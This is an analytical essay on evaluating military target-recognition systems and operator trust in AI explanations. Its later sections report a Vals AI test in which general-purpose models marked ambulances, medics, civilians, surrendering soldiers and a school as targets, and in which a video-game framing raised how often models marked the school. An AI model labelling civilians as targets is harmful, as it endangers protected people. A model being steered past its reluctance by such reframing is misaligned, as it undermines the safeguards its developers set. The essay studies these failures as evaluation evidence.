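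The other libraries measure things closer to the causes of error. DataEval checks the images before training or testing for duplicates, gaps in coverage and recorded conditions that correlate with the class. If someone has recorded the ground in each image, it could warn an engineer that every T-72 stands on the same ground. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters images to imitate changes such as blur or a different altitude, so that an engineer can measure the loss of accuracy. HEART does the same with adversarial perturbations. An engineer can run many trials on altered images without more flights, but the statistical bounds then apply to those images, not directly to flights.

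Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the usual technology readiness scale leaves out much of what determines whether an AI system is ready to field. The scale runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. A target classifier could reach level 7 through a prototype demonstration in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five further criteria, including the quality of the data and the readiness of the people who will use the system. Another, justified confidence, is whether test results support trust in the system, including when it is used under stress and by human teams. The proposal's main contribution is to test the operator along with the system. It is not official policy, and it leaves the thresholds to decision-makers.

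The US Army has begun to involve operators in this way. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes how an Army research centre used feedback from an operational unit to adapt its recognition software for drones. A live flight test in Arizona is due to follow. Soldiers can point out problems that laboratory engineers would not think of, such as a display too slow to read. However, their feedback can't be used to calculate a failure rate unless someone records every label the software assigns, including the wrong ones that the soldiers accepted.

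### Whether explanations help people reject wrong labels

An analyst's review can remove many false reports or very few. In the earlier example of a search over 100 million cells, the analyst received 118 reports, of which 18 were true. Suppose she accepts 90% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones. She then passes on about 36 reports, of which 45% are true. If an explanation makes every report look more convincing, so that she accepts 95% of the true ones and 40% of the false, she passes on about 57, of which only 30% are true. Any experiment on explanations therefore has to count separately how often analysts accept right labels and how often they accept wrong ones.

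Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) studied a similar task in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*. Students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post, and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. When the experimenters explained why the aid might err, the students trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

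That experiment explained the aid's weakness in general terms and did not give a heatmap for each slide. The result is still a warning for anyone who writes an operator's manual. An operator who knows that trees can cause false alarms may check the trees more carefully, but she may also excuse the errors she sees and go on trusting the aid's other responses.

Experiments with heatmaps have used photographs, and their results are mostly discouraging. In *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores* (2021), Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to judge a network's labels. Heatmaps were no more effective than showing similar images from the training set. When distinguishing dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the network alone. The usual automatic scores for heatmaps also correlated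 poorly with people's performance, so an engineer can't use these scores to choose an operator's display.

*HIVE* (2022), by Kim, Meister and colleagues, tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations encouraged trust even in incorrect labels, and participants could not reliably use them to tell correct labels from incorrect ones. This agrees with the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues.

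*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) provides contrary evidence. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when checking the answer with the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. A highlighted route is easy to check because anyone can see whether it runs into a wall.

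This difference seems to explain the results. A heatmap doesn't give an analyst anything to check the answer against, as the walls of a maze do, so she can see the turret highlighted and still not know whether the vehicle is a T-72. She could instead compare the new chip with a stored radar image of a T-72 from the same angle, or match the echoes with a map of predicted bright points. Both would be worth testing on analysts. The photographs and mazes in these experiments were far easier for their participants to read than SAR images are for most people, and none of the participants were making decisions under operational pressure.

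Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ordinary explanations with displays that forced people to think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. In an experiment with 199 people, the forcing displays reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A programme that chooses its display by soldiers' satisfaction could therefore choose one with which they catch fewer errors.

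### Choosing a target and recognising one

A recognition system labels an object, for example as a truck. Even if the label is correct, someone must still decide whether the truck is a lawful military objective, whether civilians are near it and whether the information about it is still true before choosing it as a target. Intelligence targeting also includes tasks even less like labelling an image chip, such as locating people from fragmentary information. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, tests language models on this task.

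In November 2026 Vals AI, an evaluation company in San Francisco, published a test of 14 general-purpose models. It gave them about 200 synthetic drone views of a battlefield, along with real drone footage and satellite images, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. The models had to mark possible military targets or say whether people were visible. The researchers did not ask them to decide on strikes because the models usually rejected such requests, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*.

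The most widely quoted percentages measure willingness more than error. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of responses to plain requests about the drone scenes, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79%. These figures count a response that marks one real tank the same as one that marks an ambulance. Among the errors, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 separate civilians, and several models marked surrendering soldiers.

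A second part of the test used real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would be about 51% to 82%. Because the trials repeat images of one school, the interval describes how consistently the model answers in this case and can't be used to estimate how often it would mark other schools.

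OpenAI's three models never marked the school on plain requests. If each had 32 trials, which fits the published percentages, the upper bound on each model's rate of marking it is still about 9%. When the researchers presented the task as a video game, the same models marked the school in 28%, 41% and 34% of trials. Trials with plain requests give no bound for requests worded differently, just as tests on oblique images give none for overhead views.

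A model that draws a box around the school may have failed to recognise it as a school, or may have recognised it and treated it as part of the compound. Asking what the building is, in a separate request that does not mention targets, would help to show which error occurred. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the test assesses image recognition and not competence in a real military operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. The test does not assess competence in a real operation, but it does assess more than image recognition, because marking military targets also requires a judgement about what counts as one. The company said that the examples clearly break its rules and that it was preparing more safeguards.

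Vals does not claim to have measured accuracy in combat, and its models are not the small networks trained on vehicle chips. It considers general-purpose models too slow for real-time use on drones. UA.News reports that Vals sees a more immediate risk in using them to label large amounts of combat video for training targeting systems. This could affect ATR directly, because a network trained on ambulances labelled as targets will learn to classify ambulances as targets. If the general-purpose model also labelled the test set, these errors would be scored as correct.

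### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 US forces bombed the school shown in the satellite images, killing at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. Știrile ProTV gives Amnesty International's count of 156 dead, which relies on Iranian data that nobody has been able to verify independently. The Defense Department had issued no official statement by mid-July, and in November it still described its investigation as under way.

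Albeu, citing Bloomberg, attributes the strike on the school to outdated intelligence and too much reliance on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-supported targeting software for the US military. Știrile ProTV also mentions outdated images and stresses that the Vals test does not show that AI selected the school. News reports have not attributed the strike to a network that mistook the school for a military building. Maven can detect objects in imagery, but it also combines other information for the people who plan strikes, so its use does not imply a recognition error.

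If the reports are right, better recognition alone might not have prevented the attack. A database can still list a building as military long after it has become a school, and a classifier won't reveal the error unless someone runs it on a recent image. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for assessing such systems under the conditions in which people use them. For Minab, that would mean following proposed targets from stored record to final approval, deliberately including some outdated records, and counting how many of those the staff catch.
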